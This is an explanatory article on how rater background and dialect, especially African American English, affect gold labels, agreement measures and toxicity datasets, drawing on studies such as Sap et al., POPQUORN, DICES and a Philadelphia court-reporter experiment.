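# Whose judgment counts as ground truth when raters and requesters come from different communities

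## What does "ground truth" mean when people judge meaning?

Developers train and test many AI systems on texts that people have labelled. A label might name the emotion in a post, mark a comment as breaking a site's rules, or score a chatbot's reply from one to five. Developers call the labels they treat as correct "ground truth". A system learns to reproduce these labels, and its test score measures how often it matches them. For some questions, such as whether a photograph shows a bird, almost all careful people give the same label. Questions about what a sentence means or whether a reply helps are harder, because the answer can depend on who is reading. The rater (the person, or increasingly the AI model, that assigns the label) usually doesn't know the writer and may come from another country, generation or speech community.

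Suppose someone types this to a chatbot: "My aunt BEEN married. Which box do she check on her taxes?" This invented message is in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In AAE, a stressed "been" means that a state began long ago and still holds. For example, "Lola BIN married", as Yu and Farinella spell it in *Variability in the prosodic realization of remote past in African American English*, means that Lola has been married for a long time and still is. If asked whether the aunt is married now, the requester, who wrote the message, would say yes. A rater who speaks AAE would probably say yes too, but a rater who doesn't may conclude that the marriage is over and say no.

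People do make this mistake. In *AAVE stressed BEEN interpretation*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, Kuha (2000) described teaching the rule to a university grammar class in Indiana and then asking whether "She BEEN married" means that she still is. Fourteen of the 40 students, 37 of whom were white, answered no. One homework exercise is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but these students had just learned the rule, and most raters get no such lesson. Raters also have little reason to suspect that they need one, because every word in the message looks familiar. Labov (1998) showed in *Coexistent systems in African-American English* that AAE shares by far the largest part of its grammar with other American dialects. Much of what it adds is a handful of small words placed before the verb, such as "be", "done" and "been".

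### From a message to a gold label

To make a labelled dataset, a team writes instructions, recruits raters, gives each item to several of them (often three or five) and then settles the disagreements. Textbook advice is to work in batches, checking each one and correcting the instructions or retraining the raters before the next. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets to see how far teams follow this advice. Of these, 314 reported human labelling or checking. Few mentioned pilot studies, rater training or repeated rounds, and many described their raters poorly. Most teams that settled disagreements did so by majority vote. Only three datasets were reported to use probabilistic aggregation, which combines the labels with a statistical model. The winning option becomes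 the "gold label", which is usually the only label for that item that a system learns from.

Voting corrects random careless errors well, but it is less effective against a misreading that many raters share. If each rater independently misreads the aunt message with probability 0.35, the share in Kuha's class, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3 × 0.35² × 0.65 + 0.35³, or about 0.28, and a majority of five with probability 0.24. But if 60% of the available raters misread the message, which could happen where few of them speak AAE, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. Paying for more raters then makes the gold label more likely to be wrong, because voting favours the more common reading in the pool, which may not be the writer's.

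Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that the assumption of a single gold label fails for much of language for a different reason. In one example, a friend asks someone whether everything is OK, and they reply that they are "just mad at my agent". Careful raters can defend labelling this reply as either a yes or a no. Plank wants datasets to preserve such variation, for instance as a soft label (the share of raters who chose each option), and to keep it separate from error. The aunt message differs slightly because the writer had only one of its two possible readings in mind. Whether two conflicting labels can both be correct depends on what the raters were supposed to label.

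### Intended meaning, perceived meaning and rules

One possible target is the intended meaning, what the writer meant to convey. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on one occasion, and he thought the speaker's meaning depends entirely on intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of an oncoming driver who flashes her lights at you at a junction at night. She intends you to believe that your own lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because you recognise her intention. If you take the flash for a greeting, she has failed to communicate, but what she meant has not changed.

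If intended meaning is the target, the most direct evidence is a first-party label, which the writer supplies. A third-party label, supplied by anyone else, is an estimate of that meaning. Writers can forget or misreport what they meant, and philosophers dispute Grice's account. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes a rival account based on the social and normative side of language instead of the speaker's mental states. On that view, the shared conventions of AAE speakers would help determine what the message meant. Under either theory, the rater who answered "no" misunderstood the aunt's message.

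A dataset can instead record perceived meaning, what a given reader takes the text to convey. The same "no" is then a correct label, since it reports how that reader understood the message. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, distinguish intended from perceived sarcasm and argue that opinion mining needs what the author intended, while hate speech detection has to consider how different audiences might take a post. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, similarly accept outside raters for tasks with an objective answer and for tasks such as toxicity detection, where a range of perceptions is useful, but doubt them for tasks that depend on what the author privately thought or felt.

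The remaining target is compliance with a written rule. If the chatbot's operator sends all personal tax questions to a human adviser, the aunt message falls under that rule whether she is married or divorced, so all three readers can agree on the label. They can agree only because the rule doesn't depend on the disputed word. Other rules do depend on disputed wording. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* (2019), the defence lawyer Qawi Abdul-Rahman gives the example of "I don't fool with them". Listeners who aren't Black may hear a quarrel, but the phrase may only mean that the speaker isn't in those people's circle. Under a rule against hostile messages, the label would depend on how the rater understands the phrase.

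*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) names the two ways of instructing raters that correspond to the last two targets. Descriptive annotation asks raters for their own view, as a survey would, and suits a researcher studying what people find hateful. Prescriptive annotation asks raters to set their own view aside and apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines, which suits an engineer whose model must enforce a company's content policy.

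To show how much the instructions matter, they split 60 raters in the UK into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. Another answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to hand. A control group got the "criteria" question with a one-sentence definition and nothing more. Average agreement between raters was 74% in the descriptive group, 94% with the full guidelines and 73% in the control group. The control result is the one to remember. Many projects hand their raters a brief definition and treat the labels as the application of a standard, but here people with a brief definition disagreed about as much as people giving personal opinions. (The posts were ones on which earlier raters had split two to one, so on ordinary posts the two lower figures would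 probably be higher.)

Röttger and colleagues object to datasets that fall between the two kinds. They count the 2017 hate-speech dataset, the source of their own 200 posts, among these. Its raters worked from a short definition that included subjective criteria such as perceived intent. A label made this way depends on what the writer intended, how a stranger perceived that intent, and how the definition was applied, and nobody can separate these influences afterwards.

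Detailed guidelines have the advantage that outsiders can read and object to them. However, they never cover every case, and they raise the question of who has the authority to choose the belief they encode. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), a follow-up to this work, notes that raters seldom record which guideline they relied on for which item, and proposes storing the guidelines next to each label. This would help with the dialect problem, because a reviewer could start to tell a rater who misapplied the rule from one who misread the text.

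### Understanding a request and answering it well

With chatbots, the same confusion arises between "Did the model understand the request?", which is about what the requester meant, and "Is the answer good?", which is about the reply. A rater can only judge the reply relative to some reading of the request.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly treats the aunt as divorced. It answers the wrong question well, explaining clearly and accurately that a divorced woman ticks "single" on an American tax return, or "head of household" if she meets the conditions for it. Another chatbot correctly treats her as married but replies that she must therefore file jointly with her husband. This reply addresses the right question but gets the law wrong, since married couples in the United States may also file separately.

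A rater who shares the first chatbot's misreading will give it high marks even if its reply fails the requester completely, and nothing in the exchange would alert that rater to the mistake. A single low score also doesn't show whether a system needs better language understanding or better tax knowledge. Asking for two labels helps. The first records what the requester wanted, preferably as decided by the requester, and the second rates how well the reply serves that. Even then, a chatbot can serve the aunt well without having worked out whether she is married, if it explains what to do in either case.

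Courts face this problem too, with higher stakes. In 2017 the Louisiana Supreme Court declined the appeal of a man quoted as telling police, "Why don't you just give me a lawyer dog." According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, one justice wrote that "lawyer dog" was ambiguous and that the man had not clearly requested counsel. With "dog" read as a form of address, like "man", he was plainly asking for a lawyer. The law on ambiguous requests may be sound, but it should not have been applied here because his request was not ambiguous.

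### Measuring agreement

Studies in this area repeatedly use four measures to compare raters' labels with each other or with a ground truth. As an example, two raters each answer the same yes-or-no question about each of 100 messages.

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater: yes** | 40 | 20 |
| **First rater: no** | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 70 messages, so observed agreement is 0.7. Some of that would occur even if neither had read the messages. The first rater says yes 60% of the time and the second 50%, so by chance alone both would say yes on 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the messages and both no on 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which makes chance agreement 0.5. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

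kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The correction for chance agreement can be large. Röttger and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a relative of this measure for groups of more than two raters. Their descriptive group had 74% agreement but scored only 0.20, compared with 0.78 for the group with full guidelines and 0.15 for the control group. The descriptive group's two figures imply chance agreement of about 67%, which is expected when raters give one of two answers about four times in five.

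The other three measures, precision, recall and F1, treat one rater's labels as the ground truth. If the requesters are the second rater and their labels are the ground truth, precision is the share of the first rater's yeses that are correct (40 of 60, or 0.67). Recall is the share of the true yeses that the first rater found (40 of 50, or 0.8). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here and stays low if either part is low. If the first rater's labels are the ground truth instead, precision and recall swap values while F1 and kappa stay the same. All of these can be calculated even if the wrong rater is treated as the ground truth, so they can't be used to determine whose labels are correct.

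Agreement between raters, then, does not show that their labels are correct. Klie and colleagues distinguish reliability, whether repeated labelling gives the same result, from validity, whether the labels capture what they are meant to capture. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it, and because nobody can measure validity directly, projects report agreement instead. If three raters all think the aunt is divorced, they agree perfectly but are wrong about what her relative meant. Low agreement is just as hard to interpret without knowing what the labels are meant to capture. Under prescriptive instructions, it is a sign that the guidelines are unclear or that raters have misapplied them. Under descriptive instructions, as Röttger and colleagues note, it may be a genuine difference in belief, which such a dataset exists to collect, or plain error, and kappa alone cannot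 distinguish the two.

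## How much does a rater's identity change a toxicity label?

Raters with different identities may label the same text differently. Researchers have tested this mostly on toxicity labels, which record whether a text is hateful, abusive or offensive. Platforms use classifiers trained on these labels to decide which posts to hide or send for review, so a skewed pool of raters can affect whose posts are hidden.

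Groups of raters differ on average, and on some posts they seem to differ a lot, but a rater's group is a poor predictor of the label that person will give. These findings are compatible, although people often cite one as if it refuted the other.

### Beliefs and the kind of post

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to score 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they seemed. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people ("I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference"). Five were in African American English (AAE) and neither vulgar nor prejudiced ("ain't no problem in cutting ppl off"). The other five merely contained swearing ("I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt").

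The raters were 85% white and 13% Black, and 59% liberal and 29% conservative. Each also answered questions that placed them on seven attitude scales. The table gives the correlation (r, which runs from −1 to 1) between each trait and a rater's average score for the five posts of one kind. A dash means Sap and colleagues reported no significant association.

| Rater trait | Anti-Black posts, rated as racist | AAE posts, rated as racist | Swearing, rated as offensive |
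|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.574 | 0.089 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.528 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.467 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.441 | – | – |
| Empathy | 0.286 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.237 | – | 0.252 |
| Belief in one correct English | −0.167 | – | 0.106 |
| Conservative politics | −0.441 | 0.076 (just short of significance) | 0.171 |

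Raters' racist beliefs and their ratings of anti-Black posts share 33% of their variation (the correlation squared, 0.574²), which is a lot for one short questionnaire. This overstates the effect on any single label, because averaging five scores removes much of the randomness in each. The questionnaire also overlaps with the posts. It measures whether people deny racial inequality or resent minorities, and one post claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with that on the questionnaire is unlikely to call it racist in a post. The result still matters in practice, because a project that recruits from this marketplace gets these raters' labels without knowing what they believe.

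Race had a weaker effect. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters gave them 3.59, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found these posts.

For AAE posts, the correlation with racist beliefs changes sign and accounts for less than 1% of the variation (0.089²). Sap and colleagues had expected white raters to score these posts as more toxic than Black raters did, but found no significant difference (0.14 standard deviations). With only about 83 Black raters, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 0.23 standard deviations either way, so the true gap could be as large as the one for anti-Black posts. The study also recorded raters' race but not whether they spoke AAE, and raters need to understand the dialect to judge these posts.

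A second study came closer to an ordinary labelling project. It used 571 posts from existing datasets and 173 raters. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters scored each post. Many of the posts combined AAE or anti-Black content with vulgar words. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower scores for racism, but political leaning was no longer significantly associated with those scores. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, and their racism scores rose most on posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Raters' race again made no significant difference to how they scored AAE.

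The same beliefs can lower scores on one kind of post and raise them on another. For example, raters who supported free offensive speech found anti-Black posts less racist in the first study and AAE posts more racist in the second. A developer therefore can't correct for this by subtracting a constant for each rater's harshness.

Such differences can carry over into software. In what they call a pilot, Sap and colleagues ran the 571 posts through Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity scorer, and compared its scores with different raters' racism ratings. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.056). For AAE posts, the scores matched women's ratings better than men's, by 0.22, and matched the ratings of people who believe in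 one correct English better than those of other raters, by 0.14. They also matched white raters' ratings slightly better than Black raters', by 0.08, but that gap was also just short of significance.

More recent language models err in a different way, by expecting too much agreement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, asked models to estimate what share of a broad public would find a text offensive. Without information about the raters, the models put that share below 10% for 37% of the texts. Among the human raters it was that low for only 17%. (They tested Llama and Qwen models and two small commercial ones, all well behind the best current systems.)

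### A cross-section of Americans

Sap and colleagues chose posts likely to divide people by race and politics. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of more ordinary material scored by a group of raters who matched the US population by sex, age and race. In its offensiveness task, 262 people each scored about 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, so each of the 1,500 comments received 8.7 scores on average.

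Black raters scored the same comments as about 0.29 points more offensive than white raters did. People aged 60 to 64 also gave higher scores than younger adults. Women and men did not differ significantly, whereas Sap and colleagues had found that women rated anti-Black posts more harshly. In a separate POPQUORN task on emails, Black participants also gave higher scores for politeness. The higher scores on both tasks may partly reflect how people use a five-point scale, not only what they perceive.

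Pei and Jurgens also compared each group's average scores with the comments' original labels, which came from an earlier dataset. The correlation was 0.66 for white raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. They inferred that white people had probably written most of the original labels. But in a representative American sample, white raters give most of the 8.7 scores that a comment receives on average, so their average is much less noisy than the other groups'. That difference in noise would by itself produce a higher correlation for white raters, regardless of who wrote the original labels.

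Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) re-ran the analysis in *Who and What?* and found a more serious problem with the race and age results. The original model allowed for some comments being more offensive than others but not for some raters being harsher than others. It therefore treated 50 scores from one harsh rater as 50 separate pieces of evidence about that person's group. When Maurer and colleagues gave each rater a personal baseline, no demographic effect remained statistically significant. The estimates hardly changed. Black raters still scored comments 0.19 points higher than Asian raters, the model's comparison group, but the standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160, so the 95% interval now runs from about −0.13 to 0.50.

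This doesn't show that the groups agree. The sample has too few people from each group to tell, however many scores each person gives. A project measuring differences between groups should therefore pay for more raters before it pays for more labels per rater.

The jump in the standard error also gives a rough idea of how much individual raters differ. Suppose each rater scores m comments, and a share ρ of the variation within comments comes from some raters being consistently harsher than others. Ignoring those differences makes the standard error of a group effect too small by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Here the factor is 0.160 / 0.045, or about 3.6, and m is about 50, so ρ is about 0.24. Differences in raters' harshness would then account for roughly a quarter of the disagreement over a comment. For comparison, Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimated that no single demographic trait explains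 more than 2.6% of the disagreement in POPQUORN, after they reduced the scores to yes or no.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarised toxicity labels, where raters split into opposing camps, to raters' ethnicity in every dataset it covers except one by Sap's group. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, reports mostly small associations between raters' demographics and their labels. The largest was between ideology and the label "speculation", at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the association between ideology and "conspiracy" was 0.06. But 34 people completed the roughly 3,000 labelling assignments in that analysis, so POPQUORN's problem probably applies there too.

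Maurer and colleagues also analysed four datasets of harmful language with a method that shrinks weak effects towards zero. Race, gender and age had no dependable effect of their own in POPQUORN or in a second dataset, on hate speech. The remaining effects came mostly from the wording of the texts, and some came from combinations of a rater's trait and a kind of text. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. In a third dataset, women may give higher ratings to texts with slurs related to prostitution. Averaging over all texts can hide such an effect, because most texts contain no such slur.

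### Diverse raters and safety experts

A company that tests chatbots can also let its own specialists decide. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety ratings that a large and deliberately varied set of raters gave to conversations between people and a chatbot. One part, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. It also includes labels from trust-and-safety experts, the staff who typically write the rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations.

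*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a study mostly by Google researchers, compared the two sets of labels. The crowd was 123 Americans, recruited in about equal numbers from 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, and each person rated every conversation. The researchers then removed 19 people whose answers looked careless, leaving 104.

| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe |
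|---|---|---|
| **Crowd majority: unsafe** | 20% | 4% |
| **Crowd majority: safe** | 30% | 46% |

The crowd majority and the experts disagreed on 34% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.32. If the expert label is the ground truth, the crowd has a precision of 20/24, or 0.83, and a recall of 20/50, or 0.40. The low recall shows that the crowd was too lax only if both groups were answering the same question, and some of the examples suggest they weren't. In one conversation, the user looks forward to setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July. The experts labelled it unsafe because it discusses regulated goods, although the rules on fireworks differ between American states. An ordinary reader has no reason to flag this conversation, but a specialist enforcing a company's policy might.

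The reasons people gave for their labels fit this explanation. Wang, Díaz and colleagues measured agreement between the groups on a scale that is read much like kappa. Agreement was 0.40 on whether a conversation was politically partisan and 0.31 on harmful content, but only 0.13 on breaches of company-specific policy. The two groups cited policy about equally often, but for different conversations. Wang, Díaz and colleagues conclude that experts know the institution's rules, while a varied crowd knows how harm looks to different people, and that a dataset may need both. The dataset doesn't include the experts' backgrounds, so nobody can check whether these also influenced the "gold" labels.

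Crowd raters' agreement with the experts varied little by demographic group, ranging from 0.16 for white raters to 0.22 for Latino raters, and from 0.19 for women to 0.21 for men. It varied more by topic, with agreement of 0.08 on conversations about gender and sexism and 0.28 on health. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) also found only a weak demographic signal in the DICES ratings.

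Individual conversations can look very different from these averages. In one, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user gets back. Among Black raters, 71% called the reply unsafe, compared with 70% of Latino raters, 59% of Asian raters and 44% of white raters. A majority vote among the white raters would not have labelled it unsafe. With about two dozen people in each group, the gap between Black and white raters is only about two standard errors, and the researchers picked this example from 350. The example is suggestive because Black Americans have an obvious reason to hear a threat in the exchange, but it can't show how common such gaps are.

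### Raters in different countries

Most of the findings so far come from raters in the United States. The larger part of DICES has 990 conversations and 173 raters balanced between the United States and India, according to *SimBench* (2025). For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) collected judgments of offensiveness from 4,309 people in 21 countries. They argue that disagreement about offence stems from people's moral values and the norms of their societies.

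Maurer and colleagues' analysis of D3CODE supports the claim about moral values. They split the raters at random into halves with similar demographics and fitted a separate model to each half. How much a rater cares about protecting vulnerable people from harm was the only personal trait with a dependable effect of its own in both models. No country had such an effect, although being from Egypt or China mattered in combination with other traits, such as social status. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both models, so a team that recruits a new panel with the same demographic mix should expect some patterns to change.

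Even a real national average can be a poor guide to how a rater will label a particular post. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that Japanese raters in D3CODE are less likely than others to call a text offensive. But a Japanese rater labelled one post that touched on a historically sensitive subject as offensive when most raters did not.

### From the group to the person

Such averages may not describe individual raters. Social scientists use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring an individual's behavior from their group's average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from earlier work on dialect. White raters may be more likely on average to label AAE as toxic, but this doesn't mean that every white rater is.

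They tested how much knowing a rater's group helps predict that rater's labels when a model has already learned from the rater's own labels. Their baseline model reads a comment and then passes it to a separate output layer for each rater, trained only on that rater's labels. Before these output layers, they added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women or everyone aged 25 to 34. If group membership added information, the shared layer should have improved the predictions. As a control, they built the same model with raters shuffled into random groups, because a bigger network might improve for reasons unrelated to demographics.

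The dataset contained about 112,000 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. For women, the model scored an F1 (averaged over both labels) of 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with layers for real groups and 62.41 with layers for random groups. For men, it scored 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. Results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar, and no difference was statistically significant.

This experiment did not include race, which the studies above most often connect with toxicity ratings. The model had also learned from dozens of labels by each person, so it could pick up from those labels whatever the person's demographic group would have added. Demographic information might still help predict the ratings of someone whose labels the model has not seen.

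In a later paper, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested raters the model had not seen in training, and this time included race. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, on about 147,000 labels from 2,614 American raters. The labels covered offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety, sentiment and how intimate a message seemed. Along with the text, the model received the rater's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or nothing about the rater.

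For raters who appeared in the training data, the demographic profile improved the predictions a little, and the ID number improved them much more. Adding the profile to the ID improved them very little further. For raters who weren't in the training data, the profile barely helped, although knowledge about groups should be most useful for them.

The contrast arises because the improvement came mostly from raters with a combination of traits that nobody else in the data shared, so their profiles identified them as surely as an ID number. Predictions for raters with common profiles did not consistently improve. The model had learned how particular people label, but very little about how groups do. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge a conflicting result from another team, which found demographic profiles more useful than ID numbers, so the answer may depend on the dataset and the model's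 design.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues set an upper limit on what any such model could learn from one trait. They treat each label as the sum of the text's general offensiveness, a shift due to the rater's group, and a remainder specific to the individual rater. Among raters of the same text, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Combinations of traits might explain more than these single-trait figures.

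A rater's group can change a gold label even if it explains only a few per cent of the variation in labels. Suppose that there are two equally large groups, and 62% of one and 38% of the other find a post offensive. Group membership then explains 0.12² / 0.25, or about 5.8%, of the variation, close to the highest estimate above. Yet a majority vote gives opposite results in the two groups. Guessing a person's label from their group would be right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

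Such a shift shows up in averages because individual quirks cancel out. If individual differences have variance σ², their variance in the mean of n raters is σ²/n, while the group's shift stays the same size. Consistent with this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that telling language models about raters' demographics hardly improved predictions of individual labels but did improve estimates for groups and whole pools. For models given instructions but no extra training, the mean squared error for a whole pool fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

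Part of that improvement may come simply from variation in the model's answers. A model given no information about the raters gives the same yes or no for all of them, so it predicts that either everyone or no one is offended. A model given different profiles varies its answers, and their average falls in between, which is usually closer to the truth even if the profiles contain no useful information. Testing the models with shuffled profiles, like the random groups in the 2023 experiment, would show how much of the gain comes from the raters' actual profiles.

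### Recruiting a pool and hearing from a group

Small average differences are a good reason to recruit a varied pool. In the invented example, a pool with 80% of its raters from the first group would on average find the post offensive by 57% to 43%, and a pool with the proportions reversed would find it not offensive by the same margin. Neither team would notice a problem, because each would see a clear majority and a normal level of disagreement.

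The same numbers show why one member can't speak for a group. A single rater from the first group disagrees with most of the group 38% of the time. A majority vote among three members matches the group's view about 68% of the time, and a vote among 25 matches it about 89% of the time. Because each item usually has only three to five raters in total, "the Black rater's label" or "the older rater's label" on a given post is mainly one person's opinion. Such labels can show how a group tends to judge when they are averaged over hundreds of posts and enough different people.

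Not every project needs 25 raters from each group for every item. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, demographic traits do not consistently explain differences between raters on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are. Maurer and colleagues suggest spending the money where a particular group has a stake. For instance, many women of different backgrounds should rate texts with slurs aimed at women, while fewer raters are enough for uncontroversial texts.

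A team also has to decide which traits to vary. In the second study by Sap and colleagues, two of the six raters on every post were Black, as a diversity quota might require. The scores for AAE posts varied with raters' politics but not their race, so meeting the quota would not by itself have protected those posts from unfair labels. Sap and colleagues cut each attitude scale to a single question, which is short enough for most labelling projects to ask and to publish the answers with the labels.

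## What goes wrong when raters do not speak the writer's dialect?

A rater who doesn't speak the writer's dialect may misread the words, or may understand them but judge them by another community's norms. People who speak the dialect can usually correct a misreading because they know what the sentence means. They can't resolve a clash of norms this way, because the rater already understands the sentence and objects to something the writer's community accepts.

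According to Jones and Kalbfeld's 2019 blog post *Testifying While Black*, a judge in an American appeal misread the sentence "he finna shoot me". "Finna" means "about to". The judge thought the tense was impossible to determine without a form of "to be", so the speaker might have meant "he was finna shoot me". But speakers of African American English can drop "is" but not "was", so the sentence can only describe something about to happen. The tense mattered because the court was deciding whether it could admit the words as an excited utterance, a remark made under the stress of the event it describes.

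"Wussup, n*gga!" can cause a clash of norms even though nearly all American raters would recognise it as a greeting. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give "What's up, bro!" as an equivalent and cite linguistic work showing that AAE speakers understand the greeting as non-toxic. A rater from another community may still mark it as offensive because they know the word only as a slur. They would sometimes be right, since the word remains offensive when outsiders use it and the text alone doesn't show who is speaking.

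### Court reporters in Philadelphia

The blog post describes an experiment that Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) published under the same title in the journal *Language*. It tested 27 court reporters, a third of Philadelphia's official pool, whose job is to transcribe testimony word for word. Nine native speakers of AAE recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech, covering 13 features of the dialect's grammar. The court reporters heard each sentence twice, followed by ten seconds of silence. They had to transcribe it and then paraphrase it in "classroom English".

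On average, they transcribed 82.9% of the words correctly, but only 59.5% of the sentences without a mistake. In 31% of cases, the transcript changed who did something, what they did, or when or where. One person turned "he don't be in that neighborhood", which means he isn't usually there, into "We going to be in this neighborhood". Only 33% of the paraphrases were correct.

Raters of written posts already have the words in front of them, so the most relevant result is how often the court reporters got every word right but still missed the meaning. Jones and Kalbfeld mention that this happened but give no rate. By their averages, 59.5% of sentences had a perfect transcript and 33% had a correct paraphrase, so at least 26.5% had a perfect transcript but no correct paraphrase. That is at least about 45% of the perfectly transcribed sentences.

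This probably overstates how often a rater would misread a post. Court reporters don't paraphrase as part of their job, and the participants had only seconds to do it, for sentences given without context. The comparison with their professional standard of at least 95% accuracy is also rough, because certification tests mostly use the speech of lawyers and judges. Some of the shortfall may come from that difference. On the other hand, the participants said the recordings were clearer than what they usually hear in court.

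Black court reporters did not do significantly better than white ones. There was weak evidence that they handled the accents better, but they still struggled with the grammar, and they often told the researchers that they "don't speak like that". One white court reporter understood stressed "been" every time. A project that recruits Black raters to read AAE posts may therefore still get incorrect readings.

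Letting raters answer "I don't understand" would only partly help. Earlier research, cited in the Linguistic Society of America's announcement of the study (2019), found that speakers of mainstream American English sometimes misunderstand AAE without realising it. Many of the court reporters wished the speakers used "better" English, which suggests they blamed the speakers for the gibberish in their own transcripts.

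Discomfort with a word can also cause a misreading. In AAE, "a n*gga" can refer to the speaker, so "a n*gga been got home" means "I got home a long time ago". Some court reporters avoided writing the word, and they often misunderstood who it referred to. One wrote "He got home". A toxicity rater who made the same mistake would read a sentence the writer meant about themselves as a slur aimed at somebody else.

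*More Than What Meets the Ear* (Alger, 2021) reports that courts expect the written record to be verbatim, but that its readers also expect court reporters to "clean up" speech that seems ungrammatical. To do this, reporters have to interpret the speech, and the record doesn't show that they did. A labelling project could hide an interpretation in the same way if it rewrote posts in standard English before showing them to raters, who might then agree perfectly about wording the writer never used.

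### AAE in toxicity datasets

Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of Twitter posts that crowdworkers had labelled. They used a model based on word use and census data to estimate how likely each post was to be in African American English (AAE). In a 2017 dataset of about 25,000 posts, this estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". In a 2018 dataset of about 100,000, it correlated at 0.35 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful". Excluding posts containing "n*gga" or its plural reduced the correlation with "hateful" to 0.05, but no single word accounted for the other two correlations.

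Classifiers trained on these labels learned the pattern. The classifier wrongly flagged 46% of the AAE posts that the 2017 raters had not called offensive, compared with 9% of such posts in white-aligned English. These were small networks of a kind developers have since replaced, but a newer model trained on the same labels would learn the same association.

The correlations don't prove that the raters were wrong. The 2017 dataset was built by searching for terms from a hate speech database, and raters labelled 77% of its posts offensive. Such a search may pick up different kinds of posts in different dialects. Sap and colleagues assume that posts in different dialects are equally toxic on average, and acknowledge that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

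Their experiment avoids this problem by having different people rate the same posts. They took 1,351 posts from the two datasets and collected five ratings of each post in each of three conditions. The control group saw only the post, another group also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was told the writer's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. About three quarters of the raters were white. The table gives the share of ratings that called an AAE post offensive.

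| What raters saw | Offensive to you | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Post and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Post and writer's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Telling raters the writer's likely race cut the share of posts they personally found offensive by a third. The dialect label had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Both kinds of information significantly lowered raters' answers on whether a post could offend anyone. Sap and colleagues counted "maybe" as half a yes, and the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either kind of information.

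Raters were told more than who was speaking, so the results don't show that this knowledge alone made them fairer. Both sets of instructions also said that "n*gga" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. In the race condition, the examples included a post containing "n*gga" that was already marked as not toxic, and the instructions warned that workers whose answers were "very different from what we're looking for" might get less work in future. Some raters may have reconsidered the posts, and others may simply have given the answers the instructions suggested. Sap and colleagues mention that people may adjust their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

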